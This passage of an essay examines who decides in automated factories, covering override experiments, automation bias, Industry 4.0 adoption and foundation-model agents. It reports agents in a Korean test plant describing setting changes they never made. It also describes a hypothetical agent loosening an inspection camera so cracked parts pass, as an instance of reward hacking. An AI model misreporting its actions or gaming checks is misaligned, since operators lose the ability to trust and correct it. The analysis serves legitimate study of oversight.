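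The researchers trained a model to predict which orders the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those orders in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old program or the new one. Among the orders they had targeted, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers' judgement improved the program, but they gained no say in how it worked. Alibaba could learn what its packers knew from records of when they departed from the program's instructions, without the long experiments Taylor had needed to learn what his machinists knew.

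In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) controlled whether merchants could override a program that chose which products to stock. The power to override reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But it helped with products whose sales were still growing, where the program had less history to learn from.

Factories depend on demand forecasts, which planners often adjust by hand. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is an observational study of more than 60,000 forecasts made during ordinary planning at four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it. A planner probably makes a large change because she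 has heard about a lost contract or a sales campaign, and a small one because the number looks slightly wrong.

These results suggest that people should overrule a program when they have relevant information that it lacks, such as the planner's memory of a customer's complaint from March. The merchant's hunch about an established product usually isn't based on such information. People's advantage may shrink as companies give software access to their correspondence and cameras.

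All three studies judge overrides by the company's measures: packing time, profit and forecast accuracy. If a packer takes a larger box because the tight one hurts her wrists, her decision is poor by Alibaba's measure, though it may be good by her own. Such experiments can show whether giving workers discretion benefits the employer, but not whether workers should have it.

### Does a human check improve the result?

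Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and accept advice they should have rejected. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

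*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
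| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

In one of the experiments, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they reached only 69%, because people rejected good advice too often. In another, which involved identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who know the subject seem better able to judge when the AI is wrong.

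In more than 95% of the cases, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Much writing on human oversight recommends this arrangement, and the negative average counts against that recommendation. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and their AI systems are now old. Better systems outperform people at more tasks, and the results suggest that a human check is more likely to lower average accuracy on those tasks. But an experiment in which the person and the AI see the same pictures can't measure the value of knowing something the AI doesn't. An average also doesn't measure how much harm each error does.

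Better information on the screen may help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, but Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024) found a clear benefit in a factory where Siemens workers inspected images of electronic products with help from an AI. Workers who also saw a heat map of the suspicious area did 7.7 percentage points better than those who saw only the AI's score. The heat map showed workers something they could check for themselves, which many explanations don't do.

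Training seems a weaker remedy. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice. The trial was small and took place outside industry, but it suggests that knowledge of AI, which employers are expected to support under the AI Act, may not be enough to make an overseer effective.

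### How much has reached the factory

Workers can lose decisions to such systems only after companies install them. Most surveys of Industry 4.0 cover opinions or equipment. *Humanoid robots, AI & co* (2026) reports a survey of 555 German industrial companies with at least 100 employees, conducted for the digital association Bitkom. It found that 81% see Industry 4.0 as an opportunity and 97% use at least one of its applications, though a company can use one without changing anybody's job. Among the same companies, 45% use digital twins, 40% use AI for control and planning, and 6% use AI that lets machines do physical tasks independently.

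Fjodorovs and Dieterle (2026), in *15 Jahre Industrie 4.0*, conclude that German industry is still a long way from the original vision. They use acatech's six-stage scale, on which a factory at the top stage responds to events by itself. In one study they cite, companies operating worldwide average 2.4 and European ones 2.34. At that level, machines exchange data, but managers don't have a full picture of what is happening in the plant. Many firms still enter production data by hand, sometimes in the office at the end of a shift, and their basic records are often too outdated for automatic planning. Fjodorovs and Dieterle also describe a gap between what companies endorse in surveys and what they do, and attribute it partly to a lack of courage, priorities and resources. Hirsch-Kreinsen's explanation, cost and power, is compatible with theirs.

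Many planners and foremen in these factories still make decisions only because the software can't, so better data alone could end their role in deciding.

The Smart Press Shop in Halle, eastern Germany, a joint venture of Porsche and the press manufacturer Schuler, uses AI to analyse incoming aluminium and steel, adjust the press to each batch from the first stroke, detect wear in the tools and schedule maintenance during breaks in production. In a conventional plant, an experienced press setter and a maintenance planner would make most of these choices. Fjodorovs and Dieterle present the plant as an example of the highest stage but don't discuss what its employees now decide.

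There is much less evidence about Industry 5.0. Oeij, Lenaerts and colleagues wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for Workforce Skills for Industry 5.0* (2024) that policy discussions were ahead of the data. They considered the concept too abstract to show what it would look like in a workplace, and said that a dataset on how many organisations had adopted it still needed to be built.

Palinhas, Longras and colleagues (2026) approached about 200 manufacturers in northern Portugal and received 32 completed responses. About nine respondents (28%) knew the concept of Industry 5.0, and 60% were receptive to its principles. The sample is too small, and probably too weighted towards interested companies, to establish how well known Industry 5.0 is. Being receptive to the principles also differs from adopting them, since a manager can approve of human-centric production without letting anyone else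 make decisions.

The 2024 working conditions survey is a better guide to how jobs have changed, although it wasn't designed to measure Industry 5.0. Eurofound found that people had more opportunities to use and develop their skills than in 2010, and better access to training, but were less able to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas. Workers therefore gained as beneficiaries but had less influence as co-designers, the role that Industry 5.0 was supposed to strengthen.

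### Which decisions people keep

People most often keep decisions that depend on information that isn't in the software, or that nobody has yet managed to automate. In repetitive jobs, especially in industry and transport, they are more likely to lose control over the order, method and speed of their work. Professionals and people who operate or repair the machines lose less control and sometimes gain some.

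Teams still make some decisions too. In the 2024 survey, 59% of workers belonged to teams that share tasks and can plan their work. According to Eurofound, team members divided the tasks among themselves in 64% of cases and chose the timetable in 49%, but chose the head of the team in 27%. They divided their own tasks least often in transport, where algorithmic direction is most common, but even there they did so in 56% of cases.

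Workers' rights to be consulted may explain part of the variation. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another study based on the JRC's survey, found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. In western countries, the results were generally neutral. The study attributes this difference to labour market institutions. This is plausible, since 80% of employees in Sweden report a trade union, works council or similar body at their workplace, compared with less than a third in Latvia, Bulgaria and Estonia. But the two groups of countries also differ in wages, industries and the kinds of work multinational companies place in them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of institutions.

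Strong unions don't guarantee good results either. *Algorithmic management in traditional workplaces* (2024), published by the European think tank FEPS, collects case studies from Finland, Sweden and Norway in sectors such as warehousing, transport and retail. Even in these countries, technology often undermined autonomy and made decisions harder to understand, although some workers benefited. Hilde Nagell's survey of Norwegian workers, also published by FEPS, linked algorithmic management to less autonomy and more stress, but these links were weaker in organisations where employees influenced decisions at work.

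EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, found a similar contrast between two car-industry firms that used AI to manage workers. The Italian firm involved employees in decisions and reported better safety, health and well-being than the Belgian one, which managed from the top down. The firms also differ in size and supply-chain position, which may have influenced both the management style and the results. At least two thirds of Belgian employees have a union or works council at their workplace, so the case also suggests that representation alone doesn't make a firm consult employees about its software.

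Many workers have no such channel. In 2024, 21% of EU employees had neither formal representation nor meetings where they could express their views. In workplaces with more than 250 employees, 85% reported having representation, compared with 25% in those with fewer than ten. Eurofound also asked whether people would be afraid to ask for better working conditions, and 25% of women and 21% of men said they would. Such workers are unlikely to overrule a schedule that their manager has approved, even if the software allows it.

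## Are AI agents in industry still tools?

The programs that assign tasks in those workplaces mostly apply rules and figures people entered beforehand. An AI agent built on a foundation model can take an instruction such as "get these parts out by Friday" and work out what to do. If it also acts on its own plan, it takes on much of the person's role in the old picture of work.

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) defines these agents as hardware or software that acts autonomously in an industrial system to meet specified objectives. A foundation model has to be central to interpreting the situation, making decisions and carrying out actions, so a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Somebody else still specifies the objectives, as in Müller and colleagues' definition of industrial autonomy.

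### From a sentence to a setting

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers embed it in a program that supplies instructions, facts about the plant and a list of functions the model can call, such as reading a sensor, querying a database or changing a setting. When the model writes a call in the right form, the program runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model can then compare the result with the request and revise its plan. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program ends the cycle.

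Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents adjust the settings of a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a chamber. In one run, the agent had to bring the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber into a given range. It raised the humidity setting from 5% to 6%, saw the dew point approach the top of the range and lowered the setting to 5.5%. The agent had to work out which of the plant's settings to change. A thermostat also corrects itself, but an engineer decides in advance what it measures and adjusts.

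Agents can also respond to events instead of requests. In Xia's *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, agents observe a sequence of events in a modular production system and generate the next control command. The tests covered 100 cases. In the routine cases, which followed standard operating procedures, 34% to 100% of the commands were correct, depending on the model. Extra training on such cases raised the lowest score to 61%.

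*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a small modular factory in which agents did all the planning and coordination. The researchers compared a single agent, a group of equal agents and a group led by one agent on nine production challenges, including a defect that set off no alarm. Reliable fault diagnosis depended on giving the agents live data about the factory, so whoever decides what data an agent receives has a good deal of influence over what it does.

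### The agents that could only bid

Manufacturing researchers built "agents" for decades before foundation models existed. Many of these agents followed the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980. In this protocol, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcing agent awards it to the best bidder.

Suppose an order for 40 brackets needs a milling machine. The order's agent announces the job. One machine's agent offers to finish it in three hours and another's offers two, so the second machine gets the work. Each agent makes its own offer, but the designer has fixed the types of message, the terms they may contain and the rule for picking a winner. Even if giving each machine 20 brackets would be best, the agents can't arrange that unless the designer foresaw split orders.

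*Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) uses "thin autonomy" to mean independent choice within a fixed protocol. An agent with "thick autonomy" can partly create or change the protocol while it works. It can express a need that its designer had no term for, improvise when equipment fails in an unfamiliar way, or notice that an intermediate goal no longer makes sense and renegotiate it.

The distinction matters for safety because, as Zhang points out, designers of the older systems kept them safe largely by restricting what agents could say to one another. Nobody can list in advance everything a foundation-model agent might propose, but designers can still list the actions it is allowed to take, which is how most of the newer systems work.

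### Agent Manufacturing

Zhang, a mechanical engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, expects thick autonomy to shift much of the work of coordinating a factory from people to AI agents. In earlier industrial revolutions, machines took over physical labour, routine tasks and some monitoring, but people still had to work out what a customer needed, reschedule after a breakdown, settle conflicts between cost and quality, and use their judgement when written procedures didn't cover a situation. Zhang calls this work "coordinative cognition".

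A factory is an instance of Agent Manufacturing if its main means of coordination is reasoning by foundation-model agents. Zhang sets six necessary conditions:

- The system accepts goals in ordinary language or another open form, without a fixed list of possible goals.
- It breaks goals into plans that look further ahead than any control logic engineers have specified.
- Agents can call on machines, software and other agents, including ones they weren't trained to use.
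- Agents negotiate with one another, so coordination doesn't come only from a central schedule.
- Agents keep a memory of earlier work and adapt to it.
- People can override the system, receive difficult cases and audit decisions at defined points.

These conditions are meant to let an observer decide whether a factory qualifies by inspecting it. A planning program with a chat window, for example, fails the first condition if it only matches requests to actions that programmers wrote in advance.

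The definition's last condition, unlike the other five, expresses a view about how factories ought to be run. Yet Zhang presents Agent Manufacturing as a description of how factories work, in contrast to Industry 5.0, which specifies what they should be for. A factory whose agents coordinated everything and whose managers couldn't intervene would meet the first five conditions and fail the sixth. The definition therefore excludes a factory that has undergone the same change but is badly governed.

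Zhang also divides the thinking that industry requires into five kinds.

| Kind of cognition | What it involves | Who usually does it | Zhang's view of AI systems in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Turning needs and regulations into work that a factory can do | Product and application engineers | They do parts of it for familiar products |
| Allocative | Assigning work to machines and putting it in order | Planners and dispatchers | Older agents already do parts of it within fixed protocols |
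| Diagnostic | Finding the causes of faults | Quality and maintenance engineers | They do parts of it in restricted laboratory settings |
| Negotiative | Settling conflicts between goals, departments or companies | Supply managers and project leaders | Least developed; open-ended bargaining is still research |
| Governance | Setting goals, deciding how far to trust the systems, auditing results | Managers | Should stay mainly human |

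According to Zhang, earlier frameworks treat AI as a service inside workflows that people design, whereas agents would design the workflows themselves. This is accurate for reference models such as RAMI 4.0, but less accurate for Industry 4.0 as a whole. The self-configuring factory in the 2013 report already had some autonomy, though only within rules that engineers wrote.

If Zhang is right, many planners and process engineers would stop coordinating work and start governing agents. In the past, people who lost jobs to machines could often move up into coordination, but Zhang sees no obvious level above it within manufacturing. Zhang also asks how a process engineer becomes a good governor of agents, but leaves the question open. One difficulty is that engineers learn to judge schedules by making them, so they may judge them less well once agents do the scheduling, much as Bainbridge's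 operators lost skills they no longer practiced.

### An order for medical housings

Zhang illustrates the idea with a manufacturer of plastic housings for medical devices. A customer orders one through a website, specifying its dimensions, surface finish, compatibility with the human body and delivery in eleven weeks. A design agent finds a similar earlier part and proposes a shape. It warns that one wall's angle is too shallow for the part to leave the mould easily and that a change in thickness may cause a dent. It then offers two alternatives, and a human engineer approves one.

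A process agent then chooses the material, mould and machining steps, and requests a date from a scheduling agent. The scheduling agent negotiates with agents that represent particular presses and cutting machines. The most suitable press already has another job, so the agents split one of the jobs between two machines. During the third short production run, a quality agent detects that an important dimension is drifting. It retrieves similar cases and infers that the mould temperature may be unstable after work on the cooling unit the week before. It then requests a check from a maintenance agent.

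The design step is closest to current practice. Companies already use design assistants such as Siemens' Industrial Copilot, although Zhang doesn't consider them reliable for unusual combinations of materials and processes. Older bidding agents can assign jobs to presses, but agents that can identify why two jobs conflict and propose a different arrangement are still at the research stage. The diagnosis step is mostly imagined. Zhang cites a 2025 benchmark in which a robot model completed about 60% of simple grasping tasks and misplaced parts by up to 2.2 centimetres, but robot models have improved since then. Zhang calls the complete factory a "near-future composite".

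Zhang also cites PepsiCo, where Siemens reports a 20% increase in throughput from changes that agents tested in simulation. This supports using agents to design a factory but doesn't show that they can run one.

In the example, people still set the goals by which the agents are judged, approve actions above a certain level of risk and audit decisions afterwards. They are in the loop for the risky actions, but for the rest they are on the loop or only read the records.

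### Should people govern because they are accountable?

Zhang wants governance to stay mainly human however capable agents become, "for reasons of accountability, not capability". Unlike the Fitts list or SmartFactoryKL's case for human authority, this reason doesn't weaken as machines improve. ChatGPT and Claude helped draft the paper, but Zhang doesn't list them as authors because AI systems can't bear accountability.

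The principle is plausible for a factory too. If a faulty housing injures a patient, the manufacturer can pay compensation and a manager can lose her job. An agent has no money or career to lose, and punishing it wouldn't give the patient anything.

Zhang's argument establishes only that some person or company has to answer for the result, not that a person has to make the decisions. A boiler's owner may be liable for an explosion even if an automatic valve failed and nobody made a choice that day. Similarly, a company could let agents set production targets and still be liable for the consequences. To show that people should set the targets, Zhang would need a further reason, such as the targets' effects on workers, customers and neighbours.

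Individuals who are held accountable for governance must also be capable of governing. A manager blamed for a plan she couldn't check is in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", and blaming her won't make the next plan safer.

Where governance begins is also unclear. Zhang has managers set goals and agents interpret them, but interpreting a goal can partly decide what it is, as with the manager's request not to upset anyone important. Zhang also describes governance as the cognition of management, which gives the crew no particular place in it, so keeping governance human could leave a press operator with no more say than she had before.

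### How far have agents got?

Zhang admits that the technology isn't ready to run factories unsupervised, citing a survey by Henkel and colleagues. Henkel's team searched four databases on 8 September 2025, found 2,341 different publications and narrowed them down to 88 that described an actual implementation or case study. They rated each system on the nine-level technology readiness scale.

| Readiness level | Stage | Papers | Share |
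|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | From basic principles to proof of concept | 14 | 15.9% |
| 4 to 6 | From laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 | 75.0% |
| 7 to 9 | From system prototype to operational use | 8 | 9.1% |

Zhang calls the last figure a "deployment rate", but it is a share of papers, not of factories or agents in use, and it includes prototypes. Only 19 of the 88 papers concern production and manufacturing control. The others deal with engineering and design, logistics, or a broad group that includes power grids, computer networks and transport.

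The survey probably undercounts both early ideas and working systems. Henkel and colleagues excluded purely conceptual work, and companies often keep working systems secret or have little reason to publish. The search is also more than a year old, and foundation models have improved a great deal since. The figures are good evidence of what researchers had published by September 2025, but they only weakly indicate what companies use now.

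The agents' purposes are more informative. Henkel and colleagues compared their results with Reinpold and colleagues' earlier review of conventional software agents in production. A system could have several purposes, and the table gives each purpose's share of the total.

| Purpose | Conventional agents | Foundation-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting users | 0% | 30.9% |
| Improving processes | 3.4% | 16.1% |
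| Monitoring | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Diagnosing and managing faults | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| Control | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| Planning | 35.6% | 6.5% |
| Scheduling | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Dispatching work | 13.6% | 4.3% |

The agents with thin autonomy mostly planned and scheduled production, while those capable of thick autonomy mostly help people. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable output may be one reason, since a scheduler must not assign work to a machine that doesn't exist. They add that conventional algorithms are still better at well-defined calculations such as scheduling. The two reviews selected their papers differently, so the exact differences mean little, but the shift towards assistance is large.

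Only three of the 88 papers showed agents negotiating. If Zhang's fourth condition requires negotiation in the same sense, at most three of these systems could be Agent Manufacturing. Zhang may mean something looser, and 60 papers showed some form of coordination. Henkel and colleagues wonder whether some of the assistants in their survey are agents or just interactive tools.

### AI at the controls

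AI has run parts of real plants, though the best-known example didn't use a foundation model. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learning program control distillation at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. It adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the task. The program had learned in a simulator to meet fixed goals set by engineers, such as keeping the product within specification and making good use of waste heat. It replaced skilled manual work but didn't have to interpret requests.

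The Korean agents did have to interpret one, although their runs lasted hours instead of weeks. The test plant consists of commercial equipment, and several research groups use it daily. Joo and Kim made 14 live runs, eight to change the dew point and six to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6°C. The agents reached the target range in all eight dew-point runs, which took 15 to 21 minutes from the first accepted command, and in four of the temperature runs, which took about an hour. The two failed runs began after other people's experiments had warmed the chamber, so the target may have been out of reach.

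Every command had to pass through a safety layer, a separate piece of software that the agent couldn't alter. The layer checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the new value was within range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the step was too large or came too soon after the last one. The check for recent human changes gave people a simple form of priority, because the agent had to wait if an operator had just adjusted the plant.

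The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setting that was off limits for that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too big a step. These figures overstate how reckless the agents were, because Joo and Kim didn't tell them which setting they could change, and the agents had to learn it from the refusals. During the runs, the plant's settings changed only through the safety layer.

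However, the safety layer had no control over what the agents reported, and in at least four runs they reported changes they hadn't made. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but described five changes, citing readings to confirm four of them. When it detected that the setting hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on its messages would have thought she was supervising an active controller.

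In runs with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the agent's factual statements had no support in the data it had just received. The share was 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol, a stronger model, which read the plant's data at every turn. That is still too high for a shift report, so operators need a record that the agent doesn't write. Joo and Kim's safety layer kept one, listing every command and whether it had gone through.

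### German and Chinese plans for agents

German policy has begun to describe agents as a normal part of the future factory. In April 2026 the Research Council that advises Plattform Industrie 4.0 published its plans for the next ten years in the *Strategiepapier des Forschungsbeirats Industrie 4.0* (2026). The council expects today's AI assistants to act with increasing autonomy and to provide a sound basis for decisions. It wants factory software to move towards agents that combine sensing, decision logic and physical action.

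The plans contain separate roadmaps for engineering and for work, which differ somewhat on who decides. In the last phase of the engineering roadmap, production systems generate their own plans and assess and optimise themselves while they run. The work roadmap describes three ways of reaching decisions, and a person decides in all of them. The person may control the machine, the machine may suggest options, or it may base its suggestions partly on that person's earlier decisions. But a machine that optimises itself during operation makes some choices without a person's decision. The 2013 working group left a similar ambiguity by assigning configuration to both machines and employees.

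The council offers a way to close the gap. It says that complete autonomy will often be undesirable and that companies should decide the right degree case by case. It also wants risk management to include a limit on potential damage, up to which staff may trust an AI system's result without checking it, for example when it compares suppliers' offers. A planner could then look up whether a particular purchase needs her approval, which makes the limit more useful to her than a general promise of human-centred work. The council doesn't specify who would set the limit.

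A month earlier, the council had published a brief on "physical AI", meaning AI in systems that act on their physical surroundings. According to acatech's summary in *Industrie 4.0 Forschung in Kürze* (2026), such systems derive actions from data and carry them out by themselves. In the brief's example, a digital twin of a process plant uses live data to simulate possible strategies, and agentic AI then adjusts the plant's controls. Skilled workers would supply knowledge of the process, monitor the AI and decide in borderline cases. The council considers the technology at the research stage.

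Like escalation from a scheduler to a planner, this works only if the system recognises a borderline situation. Jan-Henning Fabian of ABB, a member of the council, praises physical AI because machines will "react independently to unforeseen events". Most borderline cases will probably arise in such events, so the machine may deal with many of them before a worker hears about it.

Zhang reports that the Chinese government's "AI + Manufacturing" plan calls for 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, along with three to five general-purpose industrial models, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 demonstration projects. A target for the number of agents can speed up adoption, but it doesn't specify what those agents may decide. A thousand maintenance chatbots would meet it if "agent" were defined loosely, while very few of the systems in the Henkel survey would qualify as agents under Zhang's six conditions.

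The Chinese plan also emphasises domestic alternatives to foreign models, and the German council wants European AI models for industry. Both positions reflect a concern about dependence on foreign suppliers, which has some basis. If a factory's agents all rely on one company's model, a change to that model could change how the factory schedules its work without anyone there deciding to change it. Zhang warns that industrial coordination could come to depend on a few such providers. A national model would make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but an assembler would have no more influence over it than over a foreign model.

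### The case for calling them tools

An engineer who installs agents might find much of this exaggerated. Most of the systems in the survey, like a calculator, assist a person who then makes the decision. Where agents can act, separate software limits them, and a company can withdraw their access at any time.

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an assistant for plants with no connection to outside networks, whose developers gave the model less to do as the project went on. At first, the model reconstructed the control logic from PDF drawings and worked out how to search it from scratch each time. The developers replaced the reconstruction with a direct export from the design software, which produced a map of 221,406 linked elements, and the improvised searches with a fixed set of search operations. In a benchmark, the model then processed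 a twentieth as much text and typically answered in a third of the time, and the same question always retrieved the same elements. The model now interprets engineers' questions and explains the results, while fixed software finds the evidence and engineers judge what happened.

The assistant is a tool in the ordinary sense, and a better one because it makes fewer decisions. The developers haven't measured whether it helps operators respond faster, and their only field example replays a past incident. But they make a good case that a model shouldn't be allowed to do a step just because it can.

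Other developers let a model design the control strategy but require checks before it takes effect. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), about machines that process long rolls of material such as film, calls this "constrained autonomy". The model proposes a change, a simulation has to confirm that it is safe, and people keep oversight. The researchers behind the modular factory suggest that agents could write a production program, test it in simulation and hand it to an engineer for approval, instead of controlling the machines live. The factory would then run only a fixed program, as in ordinary automation.

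Safety certification is another reason to limit what agents can do. Zhang notes that the main functional safety standards are written for control logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively, which nobody can do for an agent that responds to open-ended language. One solution is to certify a simpler layer beneath the agent and let the agent act only through it. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires manufacturers of learning machines to fix the limits of the machines' safety functions.

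These arguments show that agents can be kept under control, which isn't quite the same as showing that they are tools. An employer can let a buyer spend up to €2,000 without asking, and can change that limit or dismiss her, but nobody would call her a tool, because she chooses what to buy. The Korean agent also made choices, which a tool doesn't do. It picked the humidity setting and decided to lower it again, although the researchers had set the goal and the boundaries.

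The word "tool" fits an assistant whose user makes the choice, and an agent whose program an engineer reads and approves before it runs. It fits badly when an agent decides how to do a task and carries it out by itself. Even then, the agent is like a tool in that it has no authority of its own. A company gives it the right to make certain decisions, can withdraw that right, and is responsible for how the agent uses it.

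Since the July 2026 amendments, an agent that only plans jobs and machines usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the company using it sets most of the limits on what it may do. Zhang, writing in May 2026, had expected industrial agents to fall "squarely within" those rules.

### The failed press, with an agent at work

The factory again has 48 hours to deliver 200 parts with one working press. It could use the older kind of agents, which bid for machine time, a foundation-model agent that only makes proposals, or one that is allowed to act within limits.

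| Question | Agents that bid | Agent that proposes | Agent that acts within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Managers, through dates and prices | The manager, in a sentence; the planner can correct the agent's reading of it | The manager, in a sentence; the agent works out what it means |
| Who plans? | The designers, who fixed what an agent can offer | The agent, and the planner can add options | The agent |
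| Who chooses? | The rule for comparing bids | The planner | The agent inside the limits, the planner outside them |
| Who executes? | The crew | The crew or the supplier, once the planner has placed the order | The agent books and writes; the crew or the supplier makes the parts |
| Who monitors and can override? | A supervisor, who can cancel the result | The planner, before anything happens | Separate software checks each action; the planner can stop the agent |
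| Who answers for the result? | The company; inside it, whoever wrote the rules | The company; inside it, the planner | The company; inside it, the manager who set the limits |

The bidding agents can suggest sending 120 parts now and 80 on Monday only if their designers allowed for split deliveries, while both newer agents can suggest it regardless. The planner reads the proposing agent's suggestion, improves the wording and sends it to the buyer herself. The agent has been a useful tool, and the process takes perhaps twenty minutes of her time.

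When the agent can act, the outcome depends heavily on the limits set for it. Suppose the manager requires the planner to approve any cost above €2,000. The agent then needs approval for overtime at €3,000 or the outside supplier at €4,500, but it can delay the other customer's delivery at once because the penalty is only €1,200. The manager meant the limit as a precaution, yet the only option the agent can carry out alone is the one most likely to lose a customer. Requiring a person to approve any message that postpones a delivery would close this gap, provided the rule is in place before the press fails.

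The agent also has to know about the complaint from March, and having access to the correspondence isn't enough. Joo and Kim's agents could search the plant's journal for past incidents, but they did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. When the researchers put the relevant lesson directly into the agents' instructions, the agents used it. Someone at the factory therefore has to decide which customers' histories go into the instructions. That person will influence the agent's choice about as much as the clerk who typed in the penalty clause influenced the old scheduling program's.

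When an AI agent reports that a buyer has accepted a split delivery, the planner should read the buyer's reply before she sends the crew home.

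## What changes if a machine may not pursue the goal it was given?

A planner who reads the buyer's reply before sending the crew home is usually guarding against a mistake, such as an email that the agent misread. Industrial framings prepare her for such mistakes. In them, machines break down and software works from bad data, and the recommended remedies are maintenance, better data and a way to stop the machine. These framings also share a premise, seldom written down, that a machine may fail at its task but doesn't work towards anything else. Kagermann and colleagues let networks choose their own steps towards targets that people set. Müller and colleagues let an autonomous system vary its intermediate goals but not its overriding objectives. The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to departing from this premise, because it says a learning machine must not act beyond its defined task.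 But the manufacturer is still supposed to foresee that danger and rule it out before the sale.

Suppose the factory puts an AI agent in charge of the second press and the camera that inspects its parts, and the manager asks it to get 200 parts through inspection by Friday. The agent could adjust the press to make better parts, or it could change the camera's settings so that cracked parts pass. If it changes the camera's settings, nothing has broken and the planner's screen shows 200 good parts, so she sees no reason to press her stop button, even though it works.

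### Wiener's bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a similar danger long before anyone could build such an agent. He attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so must always remain under their control. His counterexample was a draughts program that analysed records of earlier games and changed the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.

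Wiener then imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills the warehouse with bottles nobody wants, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to a horror story in which a man wishes for £200 on a magic charm and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that people who can't interrupt a machine in time need to know beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want, not just something that resembles it.

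Wiener saw that an off switch may not help if the person holding it doesn't know when to use it. Some patients with healthy muscles can't stand up because they can't sense where their limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory may have a working switch but, without sales figures, not know when to stop production. Bainbridge later made a related point about operators who watch a process they can't follow.

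The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked, so it doesn't contradict the industrial premise. Machine learning adds a further problem, because engineers train a foundation model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing a goal into it as they would write a rule into a scheduling program. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score. If loosening the camera's settings scores as well as making sound parts, training can strengthen that too, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Even if the manager has described her purpose well, the agent may work towards a passing score instead.

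Wiener also made the more sweeping argument that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. This is a weak analogy, since a slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener didn't explain why a machine would. Reward hacking can happen without such interests if the machine's score differs from what people want.

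### Building tools instead of agents

If the danger lies in machines that act, one response is to build machines that only advise. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but does not pursue any goal in the world.

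Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, according to the available data. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so they can leave the second to a person. The old division of work between people and tools would become a safety measure, except that the tool would plan and the person would execute.

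*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates the idea with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first, but most bad plans are harder to recognise. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the tool's summary might omit the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan as attractively as possible. An adviser in the factory might recommend "recalibrating the inspection camera", and a planner who didn't know what that involved would probably agree. Karnofsky's separation ensures that a person acts last, but she may not understand what she is doing.

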